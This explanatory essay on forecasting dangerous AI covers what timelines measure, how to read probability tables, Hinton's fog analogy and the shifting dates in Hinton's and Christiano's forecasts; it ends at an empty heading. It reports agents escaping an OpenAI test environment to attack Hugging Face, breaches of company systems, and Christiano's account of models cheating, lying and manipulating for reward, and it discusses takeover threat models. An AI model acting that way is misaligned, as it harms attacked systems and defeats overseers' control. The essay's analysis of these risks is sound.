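# How soon dangerous AI could arrive, and why the date is hard to forecast

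## What the forecasts are about

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Officials use timelines to set policy, investors to decide where to put money, and the heads of AI laboratories to plan research. Geoffrey Hinton's forecasts are among those that get the most attention. Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. He resigned from Google to warn that unchecked AI development could endanger humanity, as Hamilton reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (2023). His main fear is that machines will become more intelligent than people and escape human control. He thinks this could happen within years, but compares looking much further ahead to driving in fog.

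A date needs an event to attach to, and people use "dangerous AI" for at least six.

### Six events with different dates

An AI system that gives an amateur material help in making a biological weapon would cross what AI companies treat as a dangerous capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which a system could cause or enable catastrophic harm unless new safeguards are in place. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models had reached this threshold, and a Google DeepMind model set off the company's own early warning. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes these cases. It also cites a model that outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology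 laboratory protocols. A novice would still have to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures, so it is hard to say whether AI has already reached the threshold.

The arrival of AI that carries out serious cyberattacks alone is a separate event to forecast. In November 2025 one developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. At that point Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that a general-purpose system had run from start to finish. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) got out of a closed OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul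 Christiano* (2026).

*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during 2026. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, described the harm from such incidents as "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. By his description, AI can now attack without human direction but has not yet caused large-scale damage, so whether the incidents were "serious" depends on whether the word refers to the capability or the harm.

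A system that automates AI research could bring the other dates forward, with each improvement speeding up the next, even if it hurts no one directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sets the threshold at automating all or nearly all of the research and development process. Existing systems help with parts of it, such as writing code and designing experiments.

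Most published timelines are about human-level AI, which has the least settled definition of the events being forecast. It is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying which tasks count or how many make "most". Bengio and colleagues require human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A stricter definition compares AI with the best human professionals instead of typical ones. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to score AGI by testing ten areas of cognition, including memory, reasoning and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory.

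Surveys of researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. In the large recent surveys, this means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. An older survey used the same name for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. The wording of the question alone can change the answer by decades. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job.

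Superintelligence goes beyond all of these definitions and means AI far more capable than the best people at almost everything. The word can now be ambiguous, because the Trump administration has begun to use "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Hinton objects that the term has had a precise technical meaning for at least 20 years and that nobody can make a system superintelligent by calling it that, according to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026).

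Unlike the other five, loss of human control is something that happens to people, and no test score can measure it. Its extreme form is an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people cannot stop them. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano gives a practical test, which is whether a president who wanted to stop the systems would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover is a separate outcome from extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would consider a takeover the end of human self-determination even if nobody died.

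### Why danger need not wait for AGI

These events don't fall into a single order of difficulty, and danger need not start with AGI, because AI ability is uneven. A system can be excellent at finding flaws in software and still lose track of a simple errand, and an attacker needs only the first skill. Sarma and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition, and that cybersecurity, biology and persuasion are the likely areas. Similarly, the companies' safety rules take effect when a system reaches specific abilities, rather than general intelligence. Conversely, a system might do most paid work, and so count as AGI by the economic definition, without independently pursuing goals in the way that makes people worry about control.

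A capability also exists for some time before it changes society. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system. It then goes into widely used products, and only later affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

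The early stage is often the one that matters for safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so the harm did not depend on customers using them. Someone who expects HLMI in 2047 can therefore also believe that AI crossed the biological threshold in 2025 and the cyber threshold in 2026.

Hinton told an interviewer that people misusing AI account for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks", and he put AI that no longer needs us in a separate category, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. The July attack doesn't fit clearly into either category, because no malicious person directed it and it came well before anything that most researchers would call superintelligence.

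### How to read a timeline

Forecasters who take care with their wording do not name a single year. They spread their belief over many years, so that each year carries some probability. Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026, for some event such as the arrival of AGI:

| By the end of | Chance that the event has happened | Average added per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 5 points |
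| 2031 | 25% | 5 points |
| 2035 | 50% | 6 points |
| 2048 | 75% | 2 points |
| 2075 | 90% | 0.6 points |

The forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event happens by 2028, which is the early tail of the forecast. The median date is 2035, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. After 2035 the cumulative probability climbs slowly, which gives the forecast a long late tail. The last 10% covers everything after 2075, including the possibility that the event never happens.

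Two different headlines could fairly describe this forecast. "AGI could be only a few years away" fits because the forecast gives a one in four chance of arrival within five years. "AGI is probably a decade away" fits loosely because the median is nine years off. A reader who saw both headlines would assume that two experts disagreed. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* reported Hinton's view that AGI could be as little as a few years away, compared with his earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years. "Could be" describes the early tail of a forecast, so we can't infer his median from that phrase alone.

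No single year in the table is likely. The yearly probability is highest from 2032 to 2035, and even then it is only about 6%. The average date is later than the median because a few very late possible dates raise it. Leaving out the final 10%, the average is about 2040. If "never" is included, the average is undefined, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians.

The median can also move just because time passes without the event. Suppose it hasn't happened by the end of 2028. The forecaster removes the 10% probability assigned to the years through 2028 and rescales the rest to total 100%. The new median falls where the old table reached 55%, around the middle of 2038, so two uneventful years have moved the median back by almost three years. This change follows arithmetically from the original forecast and isn't an admission of error, though an observer might take it for one.

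Two forecasters can share a median and still disagree about what to do. If both say 2035, but one gives a 10% chance of dangerous AI by 2028 and the other gives 1%, the difference matters little to someone planning a career, but a government deciding whether it needs emergency powers ready by 2028 is ten times as likely to need them under the first forecast. Arguments for urgency depend mostly on the chance of early arrival, which a report that gives only the median leaves out.

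Christiano gave a real forecast in this form in September 2026, when he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats these figures from the technology site Gizmodo. They imply that the yearly risk rises from 4% in the first year to an average of nearly 6% in the next two. In November he told his audience that there was a "high risk" of takeover within three years, but he added that much of the risk lay later, so three years was never his best guess at the date.

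### Capability dates and catastrophe probabilities

Christiano's percentages concern a disaster. A month before the lectures, he made a different forecast that is easy to confuse with them. He saw a "real chance", over roughly six to 18 months, of AI systems that humanity would find very hard to defeat *if* they tried to escape or fight human control. That forecast dates a capability and leaves open whether the systems would use it. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for losing control: systems must have the necessary abilities, they must tend to use them harmfully, and people must have given them the access and permissions to do damage. A capability forecast covers only the first condition.

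In symbols, for any year T:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(capability by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given the capability by T)

Suppose the invented table describes AI that could defeat any human attempt to stop it, and gives a 25% chance that such AI exists by 2031. Two forecasters can accept that figure and still differ twentyfold on the chance of a takeover by then. One who thinks such systems would have a one in five chance of taking over gets 5%, while another who trusts the safeguards and says one in a hundred gets 0.25%.

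The formula also shows how little one can infer about dates from an estimate of catastrophe risk. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). Someone who holds that view must think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone by 2036. But they could be almost sure that AI will have that ability by then and think it probably won't be used, or doubt that AI will have it and think it probably would be used if it did.

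Sources also define "catastrophe" differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. Stephen Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center count an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, thresholds borrowed from some AI laws. A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers used a far higher threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that threshold by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Hinton's figure is for human extinction.

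Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that such probabilities are a very poor basis for policy. They point out that almost every other numerical forecast a policymaker sees comes from a validated model or method, but these probabilities do not. Their opponents largely agree on the facts. Christiano says that he has no quantitative model and no set of comparable past events, and that any number is a subjective opinion. Hinton says that nobody knows how to make the estimate, and that he gives figures to convey that the risk is serious, since you would not board a bus if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The two sides disagree about whether an honest guess about an unprecedented event should influence policy. Christiano's own guess also depends on what people do. He puts the chance of takeover at something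 like 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but he hopes it is much lower because he expects them to take more care.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of existential risk but say that forecasting in general is worthwhile. Forecasts of when AI will gain particular capabilities have more evidence to draw on, since researchers can measure what AI systems do now and compare it with what they did a year ago. Whether that evidence is enough depends on how forecasters arrive at their dates, how far ahead those dates can be trusted, and why they keep changing.

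## Hinton's fog comparison and the mathematics behind it

When interviewers ask Hinton how AI will develop, he often compares predicting it to following another car's tail lights at night. In clear air, the lights fade gradually as the car pulls away, so a driver who sees them well at one distance can expect to see them at twice that distance. In fog, a car can be easy to see at 100 yards and invisible at 200.

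Hinton told this story to a meeting of personnel executives in late 2024, a few weeks after his Nobel Prize (transcribed on Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*). He told it again in February 2026 to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, host of the StarTalk podcast, adding that fog looks like a wall at a certain distance (transcript from The Singju Post, 2026). He applied the comparison to anything that improves exponentially, meaning anything that multiplies by the same factor in each period. He argued that forecasters can get the next few years right but are "completely hopeless" ten years out.

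He gave a shorter version to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in June 2026, in an interview described in Kantrowitz's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* for Big Technology. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting* quotes him putting the clear distance at "a few years maybe one or two years". *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an essay about the interview, quotes him more fully as saying that AI "may be growing exponentially", so he isn't certain of the premise on which the comparison rests.

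### How fog hides a light

Light from a lamp spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so the driver's eye receives a quarter as much of it. At three times the distance the eye receives a ninth. Physicists call this the inverse-square law. For a lamp of brightness L at distance x:

light in clear air = L / x²

Fog adds a second loss, because its droplets remove the same fraction of the remaining light in every yard. If each yard lets through 95.5% of the light, two yards let through 95.5% of 95.5%, and 100 yards let through only 1%. The light also spreads out in fog just as it does in clear air, so the full formula has both parts:

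light in fog = L × e^(−kx) / x²

Here e is about 2.718, and k measures how thick the fog is. Fog that lets through 1% of the light over 100 yards has a k of about 0.046 per yard. The table compares the light at each distance with the light from the same lamp, in the same air, at 100 yards.

| Distance | Clear air | Fog that passes 1% per 100 yards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yards | 1 | 1 |
| 200 yards | 1/4 | 1/400 |
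| 300 yards | 1/9 | 1/90,000 |

Doubling the distance from 100 to 200 yards cuts the light 4-fold in clear air and 400-fold in the fog. Spreading causes a 4-fold loss in both cases, and the second hundred yards of fog cuts the light another 100-fold.

The wall appears where the light becomes too faint for the eye to detect, though the light never quite falls to zero. Suppose a driver can just make out a car's lights when they are 100 times fainter than at 100 yards. The car then disappears at 1,000 yards in clear air and at about 176 yards in the fog. Lamps 100 times brighter would extend those distances to 10,000 yards in clear air but only about 259 yards in the fog.

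### Extending a straight line

In the forecasting version of the comparison, distance represents time and the fading light represents the accuracy of the forecast. On StarTalk, Hinton said forecasts lose accuracy because people tend to approximate an exponential with something linear or quadratic.

A quantity that doubles every year and stands at 1 today was 0.5 a year ago, so it gained 0.5 over the year. A forecaster who expects the same gain every year extends a straight line. A more careful forecaster notices that the gain rose from 0.25 the year before to 0.5, and expects it to keep rising by 0.25 each year, which gives a quadratic curve.

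| Years ahead | Actual level | Straight-line forecast | Quadratic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5 | 7.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 19.75 |

After one year the straight-line forecast is 25% too low, which could be mistaken for ordinary error. After ten years it is too low by a factor of about 170. Even the quadratic forecast, which includes some acceleration, is too low by a factor of about 50. A forecaster who redraws the straight line every year will underestimate the next year's value by 25% every time.

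This mistake is easy to correct, though. Anyone who knows that a quantity doubles every year can multiply by two ten times to find that it grows 1,024-fold in a decade. Researchers who track AI progress usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. If the habit Hinton describes were the only obstacle to forecasting, plotting progress this way would remove it.

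### Not knowing the growth rate

A forecaster may know that growth is exponential but not how fast it is. Suppose the evidence fits doubling times of four and seven months about equally well, and both projections start from 1 today.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 35 | 512 | 14 |
| 5 | 380 | 33,000 | 86 |
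| 10 | 145,000 | 1.07 billion | 7,400 |

After t months, the faster projection is ahead by a factor of:

2^(t/4) ÷ 2^(t/7) = 2^(t/4 − t/7)

This version of the analogy holds up mathematically because each additional year multiplies the gap by about 2.4, just as each additional yard of fog removes the same fraction of the light. The fog's thickness, k, corresponds to the difference between the growth rates that the forecaster considers possible. If that difference is zero, the gap doesn't grow, however fast AI improves.

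The table shows errors in the *level* that AI will have reached by a fixed date. The *date* on which AI reaches a fixed level is much less uncertain, since the slower process takes only 7/4 as long as the faster one to get there. On a logarithmic scale, the two projections are straight lines that move apart steadily, with no point at which the gap suddenly widens. Whether the fog looks like a wall therefore depends on which quantity is being forecast.

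### Tyson's objection

After Hinton described the fog, Tyson pointed out that the argument also requires "the confidence that it will continue to grow exponentially". Hinton conceded the point with "There is that", but didn't say why the growth should continue. He then offered to make matters worse by looking back at old predictions.

The objection weakens the comparison in two ways. An exponential forecast could be too high because growth might stop, and if growth is sure to continue at a known rate, the future is easy to predict. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, and chip makers planned their products around that pace. At that rate, the number grows 32-fold in ten years. A forecaster who assumed a doubling time of two years when the true figure was 2.2 would have been only 37% too high after a decade.

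Parker Mitchell, who interviewed Hinton for Valence, responded to the fog story with a riddle that accidentally makes the same point. Lilies on a pond double every day and cover it on the 30th day. On which day do they cover half of it? The answer is the 29th, but many people guess a day near the middle of the month. On the 15th, the lilies cover less than one part in 30,000 of the pond. The riddle shows how badly people estimate exponential growth, but it has an exact answer because we know the doubling time and the day the pond is full.

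The fog can come from uncertainty about the growth rate or from a change in the process that drives the growth, but not from exponential growth alone. In the earlier example of a quantity that doubles every year, if the doubling stops after three years, the quantity is 8 in year ten. If the doubling continues, it is 1,024. If the doubling time falls to six months after year three, it is about 131,000. All three histories are identical for the first three years, so a forecaster could be exactly right until then and badly wrong afterwards, which is closer to hitting a wall than anything steady exponential growth can produce.

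The history of neural networks contains several such changes. In the 1980s Hinton and David Rumelhart worked on backpropagation, the method by which a network adjusts its connections to reduce its errors. At first they thought it would "solve everything". The results disappointed them, and they learned only much later that the method needed far more data and computing power. Then in 2012 two of Hinton's students entered a public image-recognition competition. According to figures Hinton gave in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* (Maclean's), the best existing systems had error rates of about 26%, and the students' network had 16%. Within a few years, the error rate had fallen to about 4%. A forecast made in 2011 by extending the older systems' trend would have missed this improvement.

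Growth could also slow down. Hinton told Maclean's in March 2016 that AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, might be using hundreds of kilowatts, compared with about 30 watts for Lee's brain. But he also said that computing had grown exponentially for 20 years while people kept saying it couldn't continue. AI that helps to design its successors could instead speed up growth, though Hinton told Tyson that nobody knows whether this will lead to runaway growth.

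### Knowing the number without knowing what it means

A forecaster could predict a measurement correctly and still be wrong about what AI would be able to do. In 2016 Hinton believed that AI wouldn't reach human-level ability until its networks had as many adjustable connections as the brain. He estimated that the brain had about 1,000 trillion and the largest networks had about a billion. That is a millionfold gap, or about 20 doublings. Someone who knew how long network size took to double could have turned this into a date.

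The date would have rested on a doubtful assumption about how a network's size affects its abilities. In the 2024 talk Hinton used a lower figure for the brain, 100 trillion connections, and agreed that large language models had about a hundredth as many. He also said that GPT-4 knew thousands of times more than any one person, but he thought people still learned better from small amounts of data. Network size had been a poor guide to which abilities would come first.

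Computers' progress with jokes surprised him in a similar way. In a 2016 interview published by the University of Toronto as *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, he predicted it might be "a very long time" before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people. Ten years later he told Kantrowitz, as quoted by CEOInterviews, that explaining why a joke is funny had always been one of his criteria for real understanding. By then he was convinced that chatbots understood what people asked them.

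His forecast about radiology went wrong in the opposite direction. In 2016, when image recognition was improving quickly, he predicted that hospitals would not need radiologists to read scans within five years. In a 2024 talk he admitted that he had been off by a factor of two or perhaps three, but even that may understate the error. He said in the same talk that he expected AI to read almost all scans in "maybe ten years", with a doctor checking the results. That would be around 2034, 18 years after the original forecast, and hospitals would still need the doctor. Error rates did fall, but that wasn't enough to predict how soon hospitals could do without radiologists.

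### Looking back ten years

Hinton replied to Tyson that we can judge how well we see ten years ahead by looking at how wrong people were ten years ago about the present. He said that even enthusiasts like him would not have predicted a model that answers any question at the level of "a not very good expert who occasionally tells fibs".

Hinton has used this test since at least 2017. In an interview reposted as *Four Questions For* (2017), he recalled that ten years earlier most AI researchers had thought it hopeless to translate languages with neural networks that learned everything from raw text. By 2017 that was the best method, and it had just halved the gap in quality between machine and human translation. In the 2024 talk, Mitchell asked him to look back to about 2010, and Hinton named GPT-4 as the surprise.

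One strength of the test is that it uses events that have already happened, and some of Hinton's old forecasts support it. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, Hinton said neural networks would take "quite a long time" to match people at reasoning. He also thought it would probably take between 10 and 100 years for a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which it must converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports that by June 2026 he was pointing to AI's solutions of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. His forecast about reasoning now looks much too cautious, though the one about the Turing test hasn't strictly failed, since its range starts in 2028.

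The claim that *nobody* would have predicted today's AI is harder to defend, because Hinton himself came fairly close in May 2015. The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reported a leading AI scientist's prediction that computers would have "common sense" within a decade and that people might count them as friends soon afterwards. Android Authority (2015) named the scientist as Hinton and reported that he also thought Google was close to algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. "Common sense" is too vague to score, but a reader who took that forecast seriously would have been less surprised by the AI of 2025 than Hinton now says everyone was.

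Within about three years, the same expert had offered "within a decade" for common sense and "between 10 and 100 years" for a long conversation. These are different questions, so he didn't necessarily contradict himself, but a reader in 2018 who had both forecasts would have had little idea what to expect by 2026. The two forecasts are better evidence of fog than a claim about what people would have said if asked.

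The test also mostly finds forecasts that underestimated progress, because Hinton usually starts from an impressive system and asks who saw it coming. It misses forecasts that overestimated progress, such as the radiology forecast and the hopes of the 1980s, which should also count. These weaken his explanation, because people who extend exponentials in straight lines should always underestimate progress. But they support the fog comparison, since drivers in fog can misjudge a distance in either direction.

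Even the next two years can be hard to foresee. After AlphaGo's victory, Maclean's pointed out to Hinton that experts in 2014 had thought AI would need at least a decade to win at Go. It took about two years, and Hinton was surprised too.

Hinton drew his strongest conclusion in June 2026, when he told Kantrowitz that whatever happens in ten years' time "is something we can't predict now". Taken literally, this would make his own forecasts useless, including the 10% chance of human extinction within a decade that he considered reasonable three months later. But someone who can't say whether AI will be 100 or 100,000 times better on some measure can still put a 90% chance on its being at least ten times better. The ten-year test shows that confident, detailed predictions fail that far ahead, but it doesn't rule out wide ranges and rough odds.

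### The wall has no fixed distance

The fog comparison doesn't establish how far ahead anyone can see, and Hinton's own estimates have varied. In 2016 he refused to predict anything beyond five years, and in January 2017 he again said it was hard to see further than about five. On StarTalk in February 2026 he put the limit at "a few years", and by June he put it at perhaps one or two. He didn't calculate any of these figures in the interviews, and the distances in yards in the driving story don't correspond to particular numbers of years.

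In the example with two doubling times, the range of a forecast depends on how much disagreement the forecaster can tolerate between the four-month and seven-month projections. Tolerating a twofold disagreement lets them forecast about nine months ahead. A tenfold disagreement extends this to 2.6 years, and a hundredfold disagreement to 5.2 years. Tolerating much more disagreement adds only a few years, much as brighter lamps add only a few yards of visibility in fog.

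Better knowledge of the growth rate helps more. Halving the difference between the two possible growth rates doubles all those distances. Slower progress also lengthens them. With doubling times of 12 and 21 months, the same ratio as 4 and 7, a tenfold disagreement takes almost eight years to appear. If AI has sped up since 2016 and forecasters are no surer of its pace in relative terms, the wall should be closer now. That would fit Hinton's shift from five years to one or two, though he could equally have been speaking loosely in interviews.

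How far ahead people can see also depends on the question. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, reported Hinton's December 2025 prediction that AI would improve further in 2026 and gain the ability to "replace many other jobs". That is well within even the shortest period he has said we can see clearly, and the broad prediction of improvement was fairly safe. It would have been much harder to foresee which jobs AI could replace, and how many. Learning how far ahead people can see on a particular kind of question requires scoring their forecasts against what happened.

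## How Hinton's own dates have moved

Hinton has publicly predicted when AI advances will arrive for more than ten years, so his record offers a small test of how well one expert can forecast. Comparing his forecasts takes some care because the event he is predicting often changes between interviews.

### Radiologists

Critics most often quote Hinton's 2016 five-year forecast about radiologists, when he also advised hospitals to stop training them. He later admitted he was off by a factor of two or three, which would move the date from 2021 to 2026 or 2031. It is now 2026, and there is still a shortage of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*.

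Hinton was roughly right about the software, which is now used in nearly every area of radiology, but wrong about its effect on radiologists' jobs. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work in diagnosing disease, and The Decoder notes that Hinton has admitted he gave too much weight to image analysis. His later dates mostly concern what AI will be able to do, so the mistake casts more doubt on his forecasts about jobs than on those dates.

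### The change of 2023

Until 2023, Hinton thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. In May of that year, just after leaving Google, he posted on Twitter that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, but had little confidence in that range.

Fast progress over the previous year and an idea about how machines learn had helped to change Hinton's mind. He told the Guardian, in an interview that der Freitag published in German as *Geoffrey Hinton*, that he had spent 50 years trying to understand the brain by building computer models that learn like it. He had recently decided that the large models might be much better than the brain.

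One reason is that engineers can copy a digital network exactly. A thousand copies can each train on different documents and compute how their connection strengths should change. The copies then average those changes, so each one learns from all the documents. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the connection strengths in one brain would be meaningless in another. They have to put what they know into sentences, each of which carries perhaps a hundred bits of information. A network with a trillion connections can share trillions of bits in one exchange.

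The idea undercut Hinton's 2016 assumption that AI would need as many connections as the brain. If digital networks get more out of each connection and pool what they learn, they could overtake people with far fewer connections than the brain has. That makes an early date more plausible, but the argument contains no rate of progress, so nobody could derive "5 to 20 years" from it.

### Shorter ranges, similar early dates

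In April 2025 Hinton gave a range of 4 to 19 years, which is his 2023 range with a year taken off each end. That month he told CBS that AI had progressed faster than he expected, Fortune reported. By September 2026 his range was 5 to 10 years. In November he reportedly gave a range of 3 to 10 years on the American television programme Firing Line. One report of that interview, in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), gave only the early end of the range in its headline, which translates as "AI could become more intelligent than humans in three years".

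The table converts each range into calendar years.

| When Hinton said it | Years until AI is smarter than people | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 30 to 50, or more | Roughly 2050 to 2070, or later |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 | 2029 to 2044 |
| September 2026 | 5 to 10 | 2031 to 2036 |
| November 2026 | 3 to 10 | 2029 to 2036 |

Almost all of the change in Hinton's early date happened in 2023. Since then, it has moved from 2028 to 2029, while the late date has moved seven years earlier, from 2043 to 2036. Someone who still held the 2023 range would now give a range of one and a half to sixteen and a half years. Compared with that, Hinton has ruled out the longest waits but has not brought the earliest date closer.

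He hasn't attached probabilities to these ranges, so they don't give a median date. A difference of a year or two between interviews may not reflect a change in his view.

### A steady percentage for different events

Hinton's best-known risk figure has stayed at 10 to 20% since late 2024, but he has applied it to both human extinction and an AI takeover. In December 2024 it was the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In the April 2025 interview it was the chance that AI would take control from people, and he called it a "wild guess". He repeated the takeover estimate on CNN that December, as The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy* reported. By June 2026 the figure again referred to extinction within 30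 years, according to Fortune (2026).

These can't all be the same forecast. People might survive a takeover, so a takeover should be more likely than an extinction caused by one.

Hinton's estimates also cover different periods. In September 2026 he accepted a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and on Firing Line he backed other researchers who put it above 10%. If the risk is the same every year, a risk of 10 to 20% over thirty years is equivalent to 3.5 to 7.2% over ten, and a risk of 10% over ten years is equivalent to 27% over thirty. To hold both views, Hinton would have to think that at least half of the danger falls in the first decade, which someone who expects AI to overtake people by 2036 could reasonably believe. Or he may use "10%" in interviews to mean "far too high" and not adjust it when the question changes, which would fit his description of it as a guess.

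### A "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027

Hinton's most testable forecast is about a near-term disaster rather than superintelligence. In November 2026 he told the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," as quoted in NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) explains that he meant a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack, or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. He thought the world would recover and that the shock would make its leaders pay attention.

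Hinton likened the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, seven years before Chernobyl. Later, in November, he told Channel 4 News that AI had not yet had its Chernobyl but would, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*.

This forecast has a deadline, 31 December 2027, and a fairly concrete event. It falls within the one or two years that Hinton thinks forecasters can see clearly. He stated it flatly, without a probability, so it would count heavily against the forecast if 2027 passed without such an event. People could still dispute the result if payments failed for two days instead of seven, or if nobody could establish whether an AI system was responsible. Hinton was not predicting that people would lose control by then, and he said in the same interview, "My gut is that we're still in control."

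### The 2026 Hinton Lectures

The shortest dates now linked with Hinton's name came from Paul Christiano, who gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. The AI Safety Foundation, which Hinton co-founded, runs the series every year. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to improve it. When Hinton introduced him, he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026).

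The first lecture, published in a transcript by Christiano and the podcast host Rob Wiblin, was about why AI might try to take over. Christiano opened by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called his most important sentence. He argued that training teaches AI models to pursue high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had followed nearly the same path as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

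He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He avoided giving a percentage there, but the remark implies a lifetime risk above about 20%. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada and accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If AI had a 20% chance of killing a typical member of the audience, cancer would account for a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%, so the two would be equally likely. The lifetime risk includes deaths long after the three years in his opening sentence.

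The second lecture was about why an AI takeover might succeed. Christiano expected AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. He also thought it would be hard to get people to agree to shut the systems down, since those who kept using them would gain an edge over those who stopped.

Hinton gave most of his evidence for short timelines in this lecture. He cited a set of tasks that take freelance workers about ten hours each. According to Infobae, AI systems now completed about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention. BetaKit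 (2026) reported that he saw "really no evidence" of a slowdown within the next four years. By then, he said, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything.

Two months earlier he had put the chance of a sustained acceleration at 50%. In the lecture he raised it to about two thirds, and warned that the data behind this estimate were weak. He found the new evidence extremely alarming, but his revision was modest. Moving from even odds to two to one means he treated the evidence as twice as likely to appear if a sustained acceleration was coming as if it wasn't.

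In the third lecture he discussed what governments and companies could do, including more transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He favours slowing down now, until security and oversight are good enough for the industry to slow much more sharply later. His forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone follows his advice, and three quiet years wouldn't necessarily mean he was wrong about the danger.

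### Comparing Christiano's figures

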